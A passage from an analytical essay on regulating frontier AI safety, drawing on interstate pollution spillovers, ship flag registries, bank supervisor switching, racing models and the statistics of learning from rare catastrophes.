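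The measured effects on rivers are modest, but Brazil and the United States both had national minimum standards for water, so the studies show what local governments did within those standards. Congress has set no such minimum for frontier AI. AI developers also don't need to choose a site carefully to export harm. If 4 percent of the people a model could hurt live in a state, 96 percent of the harm would fall outside that state, wherever in it the developer works.

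### Learning to export harm

States can also learn from each other how to send harm elsewhere. In *The Perils of Experimentation*, Michael Livermore gives the example of tall chimneys. In the 1970s the Clean Air Act set fairly strict limits on pollution in each area's air, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency did little to stop smoke from crossing state lines. A power plant could meet the limits by cleaning its smoke or by building a taller chimney, which carried the smoke over the neighbourhood and into another state. The country had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Congress and the agency later restricted them with partial success, and 172 power plants still had 284 of them at the start of 2011.

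The chimneys did improve the air nearby. Anyone who judged states by their local readings would have copied those that built them, without making the country's air any cleaner. A similar mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a country judges its safety rule by counting attacks on its own citizens. The rule could require developers to filter dangerous answers only for users at home. The count might fall while people elsewhere used the unfiltered versions sold abroad to build weapons, and other countries might copy the rule because of its good record.

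Livermore's larger argument is that policy experiments produce two kinds of information. One is about whether a policy makes people better off, and the other is about politics, such as which arguments win and which votes lead to legislators losing their seats. When legislators in California and New York removed requirements for outside checks on AI models, for example, developers learned that they could get such requirements removed. Livermore thinks well-organised groups gain most from political information because they have the resources to follow events in many states. Frontier developers can do this more easily than the scattered public that an accident would hurt.

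He is careful about predicting the outcome. Local smoking bans spread, although someone in the mid-1990s might reasonably have expected the tobacco industry to learn more from the fights over them than health campaigners would. Studies typically found that the bans did little or no harm to bars and restaurants, and politicians who supported them faced little backlash. Bar owners could check their takings soon after a ban began, but AI audits have no comparably quick test.

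The knowledge a state gains by trying a rule spills over to other states, so states experiment too little. Suppose trying an audit rule costs a state $20 million and produces knowledge worth $300 million to the country. A state that gets 4 percent of that value gains only $12 million, less than the cost, so it leaves the experiment to another state. Livermore traces this argument to the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman, who made it in 1980. Drawing on a model by Volden, Ting and Carpenter, he adds that states may delay even when the experiment costs nothing. If a law is hard to repeal, each state would rather see how it works in another state first.

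### Making neighbours bargain

In principle, states could solve the first problem by making a deal. The rule costs one state $200 million and saves the other 49 states $960 million, so they could pay its whole cost and still be $760 million better off. In Brazil, Lipscomb and Mobarak found smaller effects at borders where counties could cooperate more easily. They looked at committees that bring together the counties along a river and at the political ties between neighbouring mayors.

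Gerken and Dawson go further in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, arguing that spillovers do democracy some good. When a state's law affects people elsewhere, those people complain, and politicians who preferred to avoid the subject have to deal with it. California decided in 2010 to ban the sale of eggs from hens in cramped cages, wherever the hens lived. Missouri objected that its farmers would have to buy new cages or lose the Californian market. By 2012 Congress was considering a bill to apply California's standard nationally, and large farming companies had begun to compromise with animal welfare groups. The compromise didn't make it into the final farm bill, but the treatment of hens had become a national issue.

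Gerken and Dawson's example of a successful bargain is the Uniform Commercial Code. By the middle of the twentieth century, a shipping company could face contradictory rules from four states at once. State officials and scholars drafted a common code, revised it to satisfy different interests, and left parts deliberately vague. Every state adopted it. They also think spillovers make the states better laboratories, since a rule that affects a whole region produces more data in less time. This is true of data on compliance costs, but less true of data on safety, which require an unaffected comparison group.

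Gerken and Dawson concede that people suffer when states can push harm onto others downriver or downwind, and their case is weakest for harms of this kind. Missouri's egg farmers knew what California's law would cost them, and they had politicians ready to object. If a lax AI rule in one state adds one chance in ten thousand to everyone's risk of dying, nobody can know who the victims will be until the disaster happens. The friction between states that Gerken and Dawson value will therefore mostly produce complaints about strict rules, because companies know they are paying to comply.

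### Ships and their flags

Shipowners can choose a lax regulator whose own coast is in little danger. An owner may register a ship in a country with which it has no other connection, a practice critics call flying a flag of convenience. That country, the flag state, collects fees and is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity. A registry may lose customers if it inspects ships strictly, and it bears hardly any of the damage if it is lax and a ship sinks off another country's coast.

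In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker with a Liberian flag, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling about 220,000 tonnes of oil. French fishermen and hotel owners bore much of the cost. France could not change Liberian law, but ships have to call at ports to earn money, and a country can inspect the ships that call at its own. In 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, each agreeing to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships visiting its ports.

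The inspectors apply international conventions, which set the same minimum for every flag, and they can hold an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. Later versions of the agreement let them ban ships that they have detained repeatedly. The group also ranks flags on a white, grey or black list by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships with badly ranked flags face more inspections, so their owners lose time in port and the registry has a commercial reason to improve. Liberia, once the standard example of a lax registry, has been on the white list for years. The system still misses some dangerous ships. A Maltese-flagged tanker broke up off France in 1999, and a Bahamian-flagged one broke up off Spain in 2002.

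Port inspection works like a market-access rule, but inspections in French ports alone would not have protected France from the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker on its way to Rotterdam. France depended on Dutch inspectors to find the ship's faults. A country where an AI developer has no customers is in the same position, because someone abroad could use the developer's model to attack it. AI models would also be harder to stop than ships, because a tanker has to return to port, while a developer that has published its model's weights no longer needs access to any particular country. Liability could make developers pay for harm they cause abroad, but only if a court has power over them.

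### Countries that share a danger

Countries competing to host AI development face the same choice as American states, with no national legislature above them. Suppose two countries lead the field and each would suffer a quarter of the worldwide harm from a catastrophe. If either adopts a strict safety rule, expected harm worldwide falls by $300 billion, so each country saves $75 billion. The rule costs the country that adopts it $40 billion in delayed benefits. If the other country doesn't follow, the first also loses $60 billion of business to it. With these invented numbers, the results in billions of dollars are:

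| | B has no rule | B adopts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no rule** | A 0, B 0 | A +135, B −25 |
| **A adopts the rule** | A −25, B +135 | A +110, B +110 |

Each country does better without the rule whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, although each would gain $110 billion if both did. If the rule didn't drive business away, each country would adopt it even alone, since it would pay $40 billion and save $75 billion. If only one country had the rule, that country would lose $25 billion and the other would gain $135 billion. An observer comparing the two would probably copy the country without the rule, even though most of that country's gain came from the other's rule.

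*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem for three companies. Each chooses how much computing power to use to make its models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Going slower reduces the danger because safety research has more time to produce results.

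Gan calculates how much accumulated risk a month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. For a rule that binds all three companies, the threshold is 0.25 percent, which is what they lose by being paid a month later. A company that waits alone removes only a third as much of the risk, so it waits only if a delay by all three would remove 0.75 percent. If arriving early also improves its chance of dominating the market, the threshold rises to 8.3 percent. In this calculation, competition for market dominance discourages restraint far more than the shared danger does, although competition accounts for less of the extra risk if Gan removes the two causes in the opposite order.

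In the main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing they use for capabilities from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, so one company slowing down achieves about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would.

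These percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition in his model so that the companies race at the speed he assumes. If he starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, and the median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The case for slowing down also depends on safety research improving in the meantime. If it did not, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and the common rule would not slow anyone down.

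In Gan's model, a safety rule loses some of its effect if companies remain free to go faster. When every company must use 25 percent of its computing for safety instead of 5 percent, companies raise the share they use for capabilities from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed would lower it to about 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit speed.

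Countries differ from the companies in Gan's model in two ways that have opposite effects. A government should care about its citizens' lives, whereas the companies count only their own financial losses. But a government may also want a military lead, which would make the prize larger.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that governments overestimate that prize. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. On this view, a country that abandons safety rules gains a lead of a few months but faces a danger that lasts much longer. One of Gan's results supports part of the argument. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But discoveries take time to spread, and a few months' lead could matter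 a great deal in a race that lasts 18 months.

Gan also describes a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. They find it harder to hold back when they can hide their progress from each other. Countries would have the same difficulty keeping to an agreement. In the table, a country that secretly dropped its rule would gain another $25 billion, while the one that kept its rule would be $135 billion worse off than under the agreement.

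## When the harm comes years after the rule

Even if a weak AI rule would harm only a state's own residents, the state's legislators might keep it if the harm would come ten years later, because most of them would have left office by then. Delay also makes it harder to learn from the harm, because by the time it comes the rule, the models and the companies have all changed.

### What a harm ten years off weighs

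Take an official who has an 80 percent chance each year of staying in office, and who cares only about what happens while she is there. She gives a harm that is *n* years away this much of its full weight:

*weight = 0.8ⁿ*

A state official who gives harm 20 percent less weight for each year it is delayed counts it at 64 percent of its full value after two years, 33 percent after five and 11 percent after ten. If a safety rule costs her state $10 million now and prevents an expected $50 million of harm in ten years, she counts that harm as only $5.4 million and opposes the rule. If the harm were two years away, she would count it as $32 million and support the rule. An investor who discounts the future at 4 percent a year would support the rule in both cases, because $50 million in ten years is worth about $34 million to him today.

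Delay worsens a state's neglect of harm that falls on other states. A rule that saves the country $1 billion a year is worth $40 million a year to a state that bears 4 percent of the harm. If the harm comes ten years after the developer's mistake, the rule is worth about $4 million to this official.

Real officials are less narrow than this. Some care about people who will be alive after they retire, parties outlast their members, and a young governor may want a record that still looks good when she runs for president. Some AI harm also comes quickly. For example, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack in July. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and a person who wants to build a weapon with the model may need years to learn how.

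In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argued that developers have little reason to guard against harms spread across a whole society, because those harms fall on others, and that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks. Legislators can introduce voters to someone a biased lending program refused, but they can't identify the people who will survive because of a rule on biological weapons. Kolt's criticism is less true now that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about catastrophic risk. But those laws mostly require documents and reports, which cost little, so they don't show that legislators would impose a large cost today to prevent a distant harm.

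### Blaming the wrong rule

Suppose a state adopts a weak standard in 2027 for protecting model weights from theft, and thieves copy a model in 2028. The state adopts a strong standard in 2030, and in 2033 someone uses the stolen model in a cyberattack. A yearly count of attacks would show none under the weak standard and one under the strong standard, and a neighbouring state that relied on the count would copy the weak standard.

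Investigators could correct this mistake if they traced the attack to the theft. Their job would be harder if a careless safety test in 2027 had caused the attack. By 2033 the developer might have merged with a rival, other companies might have modified the model, and the staff who ran the test might have left. They would have to estimate what a better test would have found in a model that nobody sells any more.

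Laws can change before their effects are visible. New York, for example, rewrote its RAISE Act before the act took effect. If a state amends its rule every two years and harm takes ten years to appear, it will have made five amendments before it sees the results of the original version. Researchers can sometimes allow for the delay by comparing this year's harm with an earlier year's rule, but only if they know roughly how long the harm takes to appear, which nobody knows for AI.

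### Do voters reward prevention?

Elections could encourage officials to plan further ahead if voters rewarded them for preventing future harm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with county votes in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They collected data on disaster damage and on federal spending, both for relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, and for preparedness beforehand, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time, accounting for national swings in the vote and for the damage the county had suffered.

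Voters rewarded relief spending. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Counting later cycles as well, each dollar saved about $15, after allowing for interest and for wear on flood walls and similar defenses.

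These estimates are rough. Given the margin of error around the 0.105 percent, the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The $7.37 is also an average, and if officials fund the most urgent projects first, an additional dollar will save less than that. Even so, a politician who took money from relief to pay for preparedness would probably have saved the country money and lost votes.

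Healy and Malhotra's tests don't support the explanation that voters ignore prevention because its benefits come late. Voters were just as indifferent to prevention projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president to thank doesn't explain it. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over three years. The best clue to why voters ignore prevention was that they rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris.

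These tests don't rule out delay entirely, because a flood wall that a president starts and finishes in one term may stand for years before a flood reaches it. An AI safety rule would pay nobody directly and may also take years to prevent any harm.

A disaster can change voters' minds for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Experts had been warning about the state's levees since before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The difference in questions exaggerates the drop, but it is still large. A state may therefore have only a year or two after a disaster,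 perhaps one in another state, to pass a costly AI rule.

### Banks that choose their supervisor

American banks choosing their regulators are the closest tested parallel to companies choosing among AI safety rules. A bank with a national charter answers to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter answers to that state's banking department and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Banks can switch between charters. Loans can take years to go bad, and banks tend to fail in waves, as they did after 2007. When a bank fails, the FDIC's insurance fund pays the depositors, so a state whose examiners were too lenient doesn't pay for most of the loss.

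Many supervisors, including the OCC and most state departments, also depend on fees from the banks they examine. According to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen 2005), New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase's main bank switched to a national charter in 2004.

Comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because a bank that expects trouble may choose the supervisor it thinks will be kinder. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that the same bank received from state and federal examiners between 1996 and 2010. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns at most state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition. Both use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to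 5 for the weakest.

Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and 69 percent of those that took a bank to 3 or worse, the ratings for banks that worry supervisors. If federal and state examiners were equally strict, each would have made about half of the downgrades. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, and some started adjusting their books in the six months before a federal visit. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the stricter examiners did no visible harm to borrowers, at least in the short run.

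State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high. Closing or restraining a bank eliminates jobs immediately, while the losses from leaving it alone come later and fall mostly on the insurance fund. States that spent more of their budget on training examiners were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners are lenient because they hope banks will hire them. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter.

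Banks in the lenient states later failed more often, and their failures cost more to clean up. Among individual banks, a typical increase in the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings raised its chance of later becoming a "problem bank" by 40 percent, after allowing for its average rating.

Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that leniency caused these failures. High unemployment makes state examiners more lenient and also makes borrowers default, so it could explain part of the link between leniency and failure. A "problem bank" is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so the 40 percent figure partly uses ratings to predict other ratings. The figure still suggests that federal examiners saw trouble earlier.

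Changes in the 1990s support the same conclusion. Federal and state officials used to both examine these banks in each period, then began taking turns. Afterward, the banks' ratings improved and they reported fewer bad loans than similar banks under purely federal supervision. When a strict supervisor shares a bank with a lenient one, the bank gets easier treatment overall.

### Banks that switched

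Whether switching supervisors looks harmless depends partly on when a study ends. Rosen examined 2,298 switches by banks between 1977 and 2003, excluding those connected with mergers when he compared performance. He found that banks generally earned higher returns after switching, with no rise in their risk of failure, and concluded that competition among supervisors did some good. But switching was most common after 1991, and few banks failed between the mid-1990s and the end of his data, so a bank that had switched to escape a strict examiner might well have looked healthy.

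Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, used data running through the financial crisis. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter. Banks that moved from a state to a national charter also improved their chances of an upgrade. This suggests that ratings rose because supervisors were lenient toward banks that had just joined them, rather than because state examiners are always more lenient.

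Supervisors are supposed to turn away weak banks, so the banks that managed to switch may have been healthier to begin with. To check this, Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees, which give banks a reason to switch unrelated to their health. He found an even larger effect, with switchers almost certain to get a good rating. He acknowledges that the larger estimate comes mostly from the model's mathematical form, so the fee test is weaker evidence than it seems.

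Rezende's evidence on failures is more persuasive. If a new supervisor rates a bank too generously, the bank should fail more often than others with the same rating. Among banks with equal ratings, those that had switched supervisors in the previous four years were 173 percent more likely to fail (0.74 percent a year compared with 0.27 percent). Without the adjustment for ratings, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rezende doesn't claim that switching causes failure, since banks that switch may be riskier in ways the data don't capture. He also reports that Rosen's study found more failures among banks that switched after 1991, which is hard to reconcile with Rosen's own summary.

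Colonial Bank of Alabama shows how switching regulators makes it harder to assign blame. According to *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin, 2019), the bank chose the Federal Reserve as its federal supervisor in 1997, moved to the OCC in 2003, and returned to a state charter in June 2008, this time with the FDIC as its federal supervisor. The OCC had found serious risks in the bank's loans and management in August 2007, and was preparing a lower rating and a formal order when the bank left. State and federal officials closed Colonial in August 2009. The bank had answered to three federal agencies and the state of Alabama in twelve years, so a legislator can't tell from its failure which of them supervised it badly.

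### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress set up the Office of Thrift Supervision in 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed. It supervised thrifts, which specialise in home loans, and was funded by the fees they paid. Mullin writes that people at first considered it a strong supervisor. Its fee income later declined, and by some accounts it attracted new institutions by supervising them lightly.

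Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to the thrift office's supervision in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the crisis, explain that the OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely and that the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier kinds of mortgage. The thrift office let Countrywide change the terms of problem loans, which postponed foreclosures and made the company look healthier than it was. The office also supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, which both failed in 2008, and the insurance group AIG, which the government rescued. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest of any bank in American history. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

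This is the best-known case against letting companies choose their regulator, but the list of failures makes the evidence look clearer than it is. Countrywide spent little more than a year under the thrift office before Bank of America bought it, and it had made most of its bad loans earlier, under other supervisors. A fall in house prices was also bound to hurt thrifts most, because they specialise in home loans. The office is easier to blame for acting too late. A congressional investigation concluded that Washington Mutual failed largely because its supervisors delayed while the thrift office and the FDIC disagreed about what to do. Few thrifts failed in the years before the crisis, so a legislator who judged the office by the number of failures would have seen no reason to worry as its standards slipped.

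### What defenders of choice answer

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS 2012) responded to an early draft of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, objecting that its opening example, Washington Mutual, had failed under federal supervisors, not state ones. It also argued that a rating seldom belongs to one agency, because state and federal examiners share their findings. They do, but sharing should make their ratings more alike, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The conference's best point is that the harsher rating isn't necessarily right. Examiners have to use judgement, and a local examiner may know that a struggling bank will recover.

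Participants at the conference also asked who had supervised the banks that endangered the financial system. No federal agency had taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers rescued. In November 2008 the OCC was close to shutting Citigroup's national banks, yet it still rated the group's liquidity 3 out of 5. Federal supervisors may be stricter than state supervisors with small banks and still be too lenient with the largest ones.

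Other defenders argue that a single regulator would be too cautious. Supervisors get the blame when a bank fails but little credit when a new kind of loan works out well, so they have reason to say no. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd*, found evidence that switching regulators lets banks escape examiners who mainly want to avoid trouble. Mullin adds that Britain's single regulator did badly in the crisis, though Canada, which also has a consolidated system, did fairly well. Some American state officials warned during the 2000s that something was wrong. Banks also like having a choice of regulator, and in Banking Dive's *Making sense of the 'crazy quilt' of financial regulators*, the analyst Karen Petrou says attempts to merge the agencies fail because individual institutions want to keep the present system.

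In a 2002 model by the economist John Weinberg, which Mullin describes, supervisors race to the bottom if their budgets cover only the cost of examining banks and someone else pays for the failures. Competition could work well if each supervisor bore the cost of failures too. Banks can still choose their supervisor, but since 2009 federal supervisors have refused to consider a request to switch while a serious enforcement action is pending. This makes it harder for a bank to escape a supervisor who has just found a problem, and it would have made Colonial's last move much harder.

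### Who loses money today?

A bad company law can hurt shareholders years before its costs arrive. Suppose a law will cost a company's owners $100 million in ten years. At a 7 percent discount rate, that loss is worth about $51 million today, so the total value of the company's shares should fall by roughly that much once investors understand the law. An owner who plans to sell next month loses money too, because the buyer will pay less. Share prices are a noisy signal, as the studies of Delaware showed, but they give investors who plan to sell soon a reason to care about distant losses.

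Few people hold a comparable claim on a distant AI disaster. A developer's share price might fall if investors expected lawsuits, but it can't fall below zero, however large the harm, and the company may owe nothing if nobody can trace the harm to it. The people who might die own nothing whose price falls when a state weakens its rule. House prices can reflect a local danger such as flooding, because buyers can choose a safer street, but moving to another state offers little protection from an engineered virus. The FDIC's insurance fund has a large stake in preventing bank failures, but no similar fund has to pay for harm from AI.

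Large pension funds own a slice of almost every company, so a catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of the economy's value would cost them about a tenth of theirs, wherever the careless developer was based. If a national audit rule cut the yearly chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, it would save the funds an average of 0.01 percent of their wealth each year. At a 5 percent discount rate, that is worth a one-time gain of 0.2 percent, and American share prices often move several times that much in a day. A pension fund might therefore have good reason to lobby for the rule, but no one could tell from its portfolio whether the rule worked.

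## How little can be learned from failures that almost never happen

AI catastrophes are probably rare, and only a few companies train frontier models, so legislators would have few chances to observe one even if they waited ten years. We can count these chances in developer-years. Five developers working for six years, for example, make thirty developer-years.

### What a clean record rules out

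Assume that every developer has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that one year's luck doesn't affect another's. The chance that *n* developer-years pass without a catastrophe is then

*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn)*

By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. The formula reaches 5 percent when *p* times *n* is almost exactly 3, so the highest rate they can't reject is

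*upper bound ≈ 3 / n*

By the rule of three, thirty developer-years without a catastrophe give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/30, or 10 percent a year, on each developer's risk. At that rate we would expect three catastrophes in the period, and there would be none only about 4 percent of the time. The bound is the highest rate that the record alone doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the likely rate.

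*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) applies the same arithmetic to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. None has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, but this shows only that such collapses are probably at least 4.5 billion years apart on average.

Five developers would need 60 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper bound on each developer's annual risk to 1 percent, or 600 years for 0.1 percent. Even if each developer's risk were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade would be about 5 percent.

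The rule also assumes that the danger stays constant. If models became more capable so quickly that the rate of catastrophes doubled every year, six years without one could not rule out a risk of about one in four for each developer in the sixth year, because most of the clean record would come from the early, safer models.

### Telling two rules apart

A legislator who wants to copy the better of two rules has a harder job, because she must detect a difference between two small numbers. Say that developers under a lax rule have a true yearly rate of 1 percent, and those under a strict rule 0.5 percent. The number of developer-years she needs under each rule is

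*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the formula gives about 4,700 developer-years under each rule. With five developers under each rule, collecting that much data would take 940 years.

During that time, developers would cause about 47 catastrophes under the lax rule and 23 under the strict one. Each would meet the state laws' definition of a catastrophe. If catastrophes were rarer, the comparison would take longer but require about the same number of them. At rates of 10 and 5 percent, it would take 430 developer-years under each rule, with about 65 catastrophes in total. At 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it would take 47,000 developer-years under each rule, with about 70 catastrophes in total.

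Legislators don't need a scientist's standard of proof, and might act on a modest shift in the odds. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the strict rule halves a 1 percent risk and that it does nothing. Each state has one developer, and ten years pass without a catastrophe in either. Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by how much more probable the record is if the rule works:

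*odds = (0.995 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.05 to 1*

She was 50 percent sure that the strict rule worked, and now she is 51 percent sure. The lax state's record doesn't affect the result, because its rate is 1 percent on either view. More developer-years help slowly:

| Clean developer-years under the strict rule | Time for five developers | Highest yearly rate the record leaves open | Odds that the rule halves the risk | Chance of such a record if it does |
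|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 26% | 1.05 to 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 6 years | 9.5% | 1.16 to 1 | 86% |
| 100 | 20 years | 3.0% | 1.7 to 1 | 61% |
| 300 | 60 years | 1.0% | 4.5 to 1 | 22% |
| 600 | 120 years | 0.5% | 20 to 1 | 5% |

Odds of 20 to 1 would convince most people, but even if the rule works, the chance of going 600 developer-years without a catastrophe is only one in twenty.

She might instead know that one state's rule is twice as safe as the other's without knowing which. If both states then went decades without a catastrophe, her odds would stay at 1 to 1. A single catastrophe would move them to 2 to 1 that the state where it happened has the worse rule, so she would still be wrong one time in three if she blamed that rule.

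### The same models in every state

Airlines deal with rare accidents partly by combining their data. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning from All Operations* (2022) recommends pooling data from many operators, industry sectors and regions. Pooling works well for airlines because there are millions of flights, and most failures on one flight don't affect the others.

Counting the fifty American states separately adds no evidence about flaws in the models when people in every state use models from the same five developers. If one of those models has a flaw that helps someone build a weapon, the flaw is present in every state. Six years without a failure therefore provide only thirty developer-years of evidence, and the rule of three still gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on the annual failure rate. Treating each state's record as independent would wrongly give 1,500 records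 and a bound of 0.2 percent.

Statisticians allow for partial overlap with a formula. If *m* states have records with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, their average is worth as much as

*m / (1 + (m − 1)r)*

independent states. With no correlation, fifty states count as fifty. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as about two, and if their records always match they count as one.

Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, which weakens the evidence further. If the most likely cause of disaster were a weakness common to all five laboratories, thirty developer-years would provide little more evidence than six, and the record would not rule out a yearly disaster rate as high as about 40 percent.

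The Illinois audit also covers models that Ohioans use, so a catastrophe in Ohio would count against the audit as much as against Ohio's lack of one. Countries with their own developers add more evidence than states do, and harms that depend on local safeguards, such as checks on who may open an account, vary more from place to place. Even so, another jurisdiction adds much less evidence than another developer whose models could fail for different reasons.

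### When nothing fails, the cheaper rule looks better

Woo (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* that recorded history is only one version of what could have happened, although actuaries treat past losses as fixed. Suppose the two states with one developer each have true annual catastrophe rates of 1 percent in the lax state and 0.5 percent in the strict one. If their next ten years were played out many times, 86 percent of the runs would have no catastrophe in either state, 9 percent would have catastrophes only in the lax state, and 4 percent only in the strict state.

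Legislators elsewhere will therefore usually see no catastrophe under either rule. If they copy the cheaper rule whenever the strict one hasn't visibly done better, they will choose the lax rule about nine times in ten. Yet if a catastrophe costs $100 billion, halving a 1 percent annual risk is worth $500 million a year, a hundred times the price of a $5 million audit. More competition would make things worse by speeding up the copying without adding evidence about safety.

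Denrell and March (2001) describe a related problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. When people and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, they stop collecting information about the options they drop. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell writes in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates.

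A state that overestimates its audit rule will keep it and may eventually discover the mistake, but one that underestimates the rule will repeal it and learn nothing more about it. Underestimating is the natural first mistake with rules against rare catastrophes, because the state pays for the rule every year while the benefit is an event that doesn't happen. A state that overestimates a lax rule will also discover the mistake eventually, but possibly through a catastrophe.

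The hot stove effect can also turn legislators against a lax rule. Denrell and March use the effect to explain why people seem to avoid risk. If the first AI catastrophe happens in a lightly regulated state, legislators everywhere may permanently reject light regulation, even if that state was only unlucky. If the first catastrophe happens in Illinois, they may reject audits in the same way. Denrell and March add that slower learning reduces this bias but also lets people keep bad options for longer.

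Other research on learning suggests that legislators would underrate the danger even with a slightly longer record. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* models people who choose whatever turned out best in similar past situations. In one experiment, a risky choice occasionally lost the player 10 points. Right after a loss, a player who chose this way would have fewer than five similar situations to draw on, and would probably give the loss too little weight. If a loss comes once in twenty tries on average, someone who draws on five tries has a 77 percent chance of having seen no losses.

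Savings also get more attention because they appear sooner and closer to home. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* describes work by Daniel Levinthal and James March on managers' bias toward noticing results that are near in time and place. A governor who drops an audit rule can point to the developers' savings at the end of the year.

### What people make of one disaster or none

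Organisations try to learn from events that have happened once or never. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they do this. They can learn more from an event by examining it in greater detail and from more points of view, or they can simulate experience they haven't had.

An inquiry into an AI catastrophe could establish hundreds of facts, including who approved the release, which tests the model passed and who ignored a warning. This would give legislators a lot of evidence about how the failure happened, but almost none about how often to expect another, because all of it would come from one event. March and colleagues don't claim that methods like this reliably produce true beliefs, or even agreement.

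People can also agree on an explanation that is wrong. Rerup and Zbaracki (2021) distinguish between valid organisational learning, which helps people understand, predict and control events, and reliable learning, which produces a public, stable and shared understanding. They criticise earlier work for leaving out conflict, as if everyone wanted the truth and would accept it once somebody found it. After an AI catastrophe, the developer would have reason to blame the user, the user's lawyers would blame the developer, and the state's governor might blame Washington. A commission could settle the dispute with a wrong account that everyone accepts.

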